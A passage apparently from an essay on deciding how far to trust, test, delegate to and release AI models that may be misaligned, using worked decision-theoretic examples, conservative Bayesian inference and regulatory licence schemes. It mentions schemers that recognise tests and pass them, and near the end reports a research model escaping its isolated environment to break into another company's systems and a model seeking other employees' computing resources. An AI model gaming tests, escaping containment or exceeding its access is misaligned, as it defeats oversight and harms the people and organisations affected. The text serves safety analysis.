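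An attribute that singles out fewer patients limits the damage. If 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10%, a misaligned AI can get only those 10% mistreated. It can't get the other 90% treated, because the designer treats a group only if at least half of it seems to need treatment, and half of 90% is more than 30%. In general, when fewer than a third of patients need treatment, singling out a share q of them (up to the share who need treatment) gives a best payoff of q and a worst payoff of −q. If α is the weight on the worst case, then

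expected payoff = (1 − α) × q − α × q = q(1 − 2α).

Fudenberg and Liang note that α can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. If α is below 1/2, the designer should choose the largest useful q. If α is above 1/2, the designer should tell the AI nothing, and if it is 1/2, every q is equally good. A designer who applies the principle of indifference to "aligned" and "misaligned" sets α to 1/2 and so has no reason to prefer any q. If the designer instead applies the principle to four hypotheses, three of them misaligned, α is 3/4 and the designer should tell the AI nothing.

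When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, there is also a useful compromise. The table shows the options when 40% need it.

| Attribute given to the AI | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Best option if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| singles out just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

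Beyond 20%, a misaligned AI could get the rest of the patients treated instead, so the worst payoff drops sharply.

The main result is that the designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave the remaining patients together. This works even better if the designer can limit how misleading an attribute could be. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and α is 1/2. The best attribute then singles out about 16% of patients, and the designer knows that at least 16% of any group it picks out need treatment. The payoff is 0.16 at best and −0.11 at worst, which averages about 0.03. With this limit on how misleading an attribute could be, giving the AI some information is worthwhile until α reaches about 0.71, but the designer must know the limit without relying on the AI.

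The model takes α as given, so the quality of its recommendations depends on the quality of the designer's credence. Some recommendations hold across a range of credences. If 40% of patients need treatment and α lies between 0.02 and 0.45, singling out just under 20% is better than giving no attribute at every value in the range. Whether to single out 40% is unclear, because doing so is worth 0.38 at one end of the range and −0.05 at the other. If the range extends above 1/2, it is no longer clear that revealing any attribute is better than revealing none.

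But the limit on harm doesn't depend on α. A designer who will accept the mistreatment of at most 10% of patients can choose q to meet that limit without assigning a credence to misalignment. The limit holds only if the AI can't influence the outcome in any other way, which is easier to ensure for a hospital's prediction tool than for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

### Delegating one decision or every decision

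Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person (the principal) should let an agent decide on their behalf. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the decisions and options it has access to).

Delegating every possible decision to an agent requires strong conditions. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must "totally trust" its beliefs. For any quantity X and any number t, learning that the agent expects X to be at least t must lead the principal to expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from the principal's, the principal must also come to share the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. Otherwise, the principal would still prefer some act a to another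 act b when the agent would choose b. If the set of possible acts is rich enough, some decision would depend on that disagreement, and the principal should not have delegated it.

Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a principal with a credence of 0.5 in rain will be offered a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The agent's credence in rain is 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't. The principal should let the agent decide, whatever x is, because the agent never does worse than the principal would alone. The agent is too cautious if x is 0.9, since it will refuse the bet even when its credence is 0.6, although a principal who knew this credence would be sure of rain and would accept.

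In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides alone, she opens it, for an expected payoff of 2. Bob can first rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he opens it too often or too rarely. Letting him decide is therefore worth only 1.92 to Alice, so she should decide for herself.

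If Alice doesn't know whether Bob shares her values, and m is her credence that he is misaligned in this way, delegating is worth 2.33 − 0.42m. This is more than 2 as long as m is below about 0.8. Because even a misaligned Bob does little harm, almost any range of credences would support delegating.

A misaligned agent can also be better than no agent. Suppose the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice expects to lose by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can again rule out one amount, but he weighs gains and losses by their square roots. Letting him decide is worth about $23 to Alice, compared with $29 if he shared her values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50, but she would then expect to lose about $27. They count refusing a bad box as a gain, and subtracting the fee from each box's contents makes this gain look larger.

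The actions available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or values. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose among three kinds of box and Bob among five. The average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob, because the two extra kinds are both profitable. But suppose the more profitable of the two instead contained −20, and a misaligned Bob would open it while an aligned Bob would not. Delegating would then be worth 0.9 if Bob were aligned and −3.1 if he were misaligned. Alice should delegate only if her credence in misalignment is below about 0.06, so a range from 0.02 to 0.3 would leave the decision open. Removing a model's access to the few most dangerous actions could therefore help a developer more than refining the credence that the model is misaligned.

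Herrmann and colleagues assume the principal has one exact prior over the state of the world and the agent's beliefs and values, but they don't say how to choose it. They suggest that the principal could learn by delegating repeatedly and observing the results, and their simulations converge on the best policy. They acknowledge that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It would be especially unreliable with a schemer, which would have a reason to decide well in early trials.

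### What a test is worth

One can calculate how much evidence it takes to bring developers with different priors to the same decision. In the earlier release example, full release was best if the credence in misalignment was below 1/15, and limited release was best between 1/15 and 0.4. To bring a credence down to a threshold, the evidence must favour alignment by a likelihood ratio of

starting odds of misalignment ÷ odds at the threshold.

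A credence of 1/15 corresponds to odds of 1 to 14, and a credence of 0.4 to odds of 2 to 3. The table also shows how many passes are needed on a test that aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models pass 30% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

| Starting credence in misalignment | Ratio needed for full release | Passes | Ratio needed for limited release | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
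| 0.3 | 6 | 2 | already below 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 126 | 5 | 13.5 | 3 |

Assigning equal credences gives a starting credence of 0.5 in the two-way division and 0.75 in the four-way one, but with tests this good, one more passed test makes up the difference.

But if 5% of misaligned models would recognise every test and pass it, even a perfect record can't favour alignment by more than 20 to 1. A developer who starts with a credence of 0.75 in misalignment could never justify full release by adding tests of the same kind. To do that, they would have to start below about 0.59.

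A test can also be useful when passing it would not justify a wider release, because a failure might lead the developer to restrict release further. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.3 that the model is misaligned. Without a test, the best choice is limited release, which is worth 0.1. If the model passes, the credence falls to 0.125 and limited release is still best. If it fails, the credence rises to 0.75 and the developer should withhold the model. Choosing after seeing the result is worth about 0.2 on average, so the test adds about 0.1.

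| Credence in misalignment | Value without the test | Value with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The test is worth at least 0.04 at every credence between 0.02 and 0.3. A developer with that range should therefore run the test before choosing between full and limited release if its drawbacks, including delay, amount to less than 0.04. This does not hold for a vacuous credence, which spans the whole range from 0 to 1, because that range includes values at which the test is worth nothing. Below 0.01, the developer would release the model fully even if it failed, and above 2/3, the developer would withhold it even if it passed.

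### The worst prior that fits partial beliefs

Safety engineers use conservative Bayesian inference to draw conclusions from test results when they can't specify a full prior. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method for safety-critical systems, and according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), it prevents "dangerously optimistic claims". An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs, in effect a credal set, and reports the least favourable result.

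*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, including one that puts a credence of 0.9 on a failure probability just below 0.001 and 0.1 on one just above it. Runs without failure are almost equally likely in both cases, so the assessor's guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many there are. But after 500 runs without failure, the assessor can be at least 99.8% confident in the weaker claim that the probability is below 0.01, because a system with a higher failure probability would almost certainly have failed by then.

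Sometimes no practical amount of testing is enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites work on autonomous vehicles that used the method to identify conditions under which road testing can't demonstrate the required level of safety.

An AI developer might be able to defend an upper limit of 0.3 on the credence in misalignment and an upper limit of one half on the share of misaligned models that would recognise a given test. If the model passes the test from the previous tables, the highest credence in misalignment consistent with these limits is 0.22. Without the second limit, it would still be 0.3, because every misaligned model might have recognised the test. The developer must have a reason for each limit but doesn't have to divide the remaining credence among hypotheses.

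*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) emphasises that the worst-case prior doesn't represent what the assessor believes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that no single prior is the worst for every purpose, and that using the worst prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. The test-value table illustrates this. For a decision about full release, the worst credence between 0.02 and 0.3 is 0.3. A developer who used that credence to decide whether to run the test would value the test at 0.10, although it might be worth only 0.04.

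### Licences as bets

A model's developer often knows more about it than a regulator does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose using the developer's willingness to bet on its model as evidence. In their setup, the regulator can see only test results, not the model's internals. It charges an entry fee and offers licences under which the developer's earnings depend on those results.

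The credal set in their theory contains the probability distributions over test results that the regulator counts as non-compliant. It doesn't represent anyone's beliefs about the model's goals. The regulator wants every non-compliant developer to expect to earn no more than the fee from any licence, and every compliant developer to expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence. Non-compliant developers would then choose to stay out of the market.

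For example, suppose a licence pays 100 if a model passes three independent tests and nothing otherwise. If a compliant model passes each test 90% of the time and a non-compliant model 30% of the time, their developers can expect 72.9 and 2.7 respectively. With an application fee of 10, only the developer of the compliant model should apply.

This assumes that developers know which kind of model they have. A developer with credence m that its model is non-compliant can expect a payoff of 72.9 − 70.2m before the fee, so it should accept a fee of 10 whenever m is below about 0.9. The regulator would then learn very little from its application. With a fee of 68, the developer should apply only if m is below about 0.07, roughly the threshold for full release in the earlier example, so the regulator can learn something about the developer's credence without asking for it. But a developer whose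 credences range from 0.02 to 0.3 could reasonably apply or not, and even a confident developer may have been wrong about its prior.

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant set is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Many ordinary rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 80% on both accuracy and fairness. One model scores 100% on accuracy and 70% on fairness, and another scores the reverse. Both models fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random scores 85% on each measure and passes. The regulator could ban such mixtures by treating their results as non-compliant, but this would also exclude a single model that scores 85% on each measure.

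In one experiment, the researchers set a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250 for models that classify photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The licence value of a model trained to avoid this shortcut rose to the maximum as results came in, while an ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee. The difference came mainly from hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land.

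The scheme works here because the tests include cases where the shortcut fails. A schemer that recognises every test would produce the same results as an aligned model, so it would count as the same type in this theory. Its developer could buy the licence in good faith and earn the full amount.

### Safety cases and models kept in-house

Developers have begun to require explicit safety arguments during training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such a safety case "an aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models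 harder to analyse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees use a model outside the isolated environment, it must be tested for alignment and for how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before public release.

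Like Fudenberg and Liang's limits on an AI's influence, this approach restricts what a model can affect while its alignment is in doubt. It also leaves room for judgement, because under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds independent evaluations by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

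The reviews that the Japanese report describes depend on tests and safeguards, not on a numerical credence in misaligned goals. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to say when there is enough evidence. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. How much more evidence OpenAI needed depended on its initial credence in misaligned goals and the credence it would accept. A safety case could state partial beliefs about both, and outsiders could then use conservative Bayesian inference to check whether the evidence was strong enough.

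Delay also carries risk. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Models in ordinary internal use can misbehave too. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, its new monitoring caught many more such actions. In one low-severity case, the model tried to get into other employees' computing resources without a good reason.

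*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The earlier release example gave withholding a value of 0 in every case, which is reasonable only if nobody uses the model. Suppose instead that internal use is worth 0.2 if the model is aligned and −0.2 if it is misaligned. If p is the credence in misalignment, the expected value of internal use is 0.2 − 0.4p.

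| Credence in misalignment | Best option |
|---|---|
| below 1/15 | full release |
| 1/15 to 1/3 | limited release |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | internal use only |
| above 1/2 | no use at all |

"Withholding" thus covers two different options, and a developer that confuses them might go on using a model that it should shut down.

Internal use can be worse than limited release if employees give the model access that customers would not. If a misaligned model with access to the company's source code would cause a loss of 0.9, internal use is worth 0.2 − 1.1p. Limited release, with the same restrictions for customers and employees, is worth 0.4 − p, which is higher at every credence p from 0 to 1.
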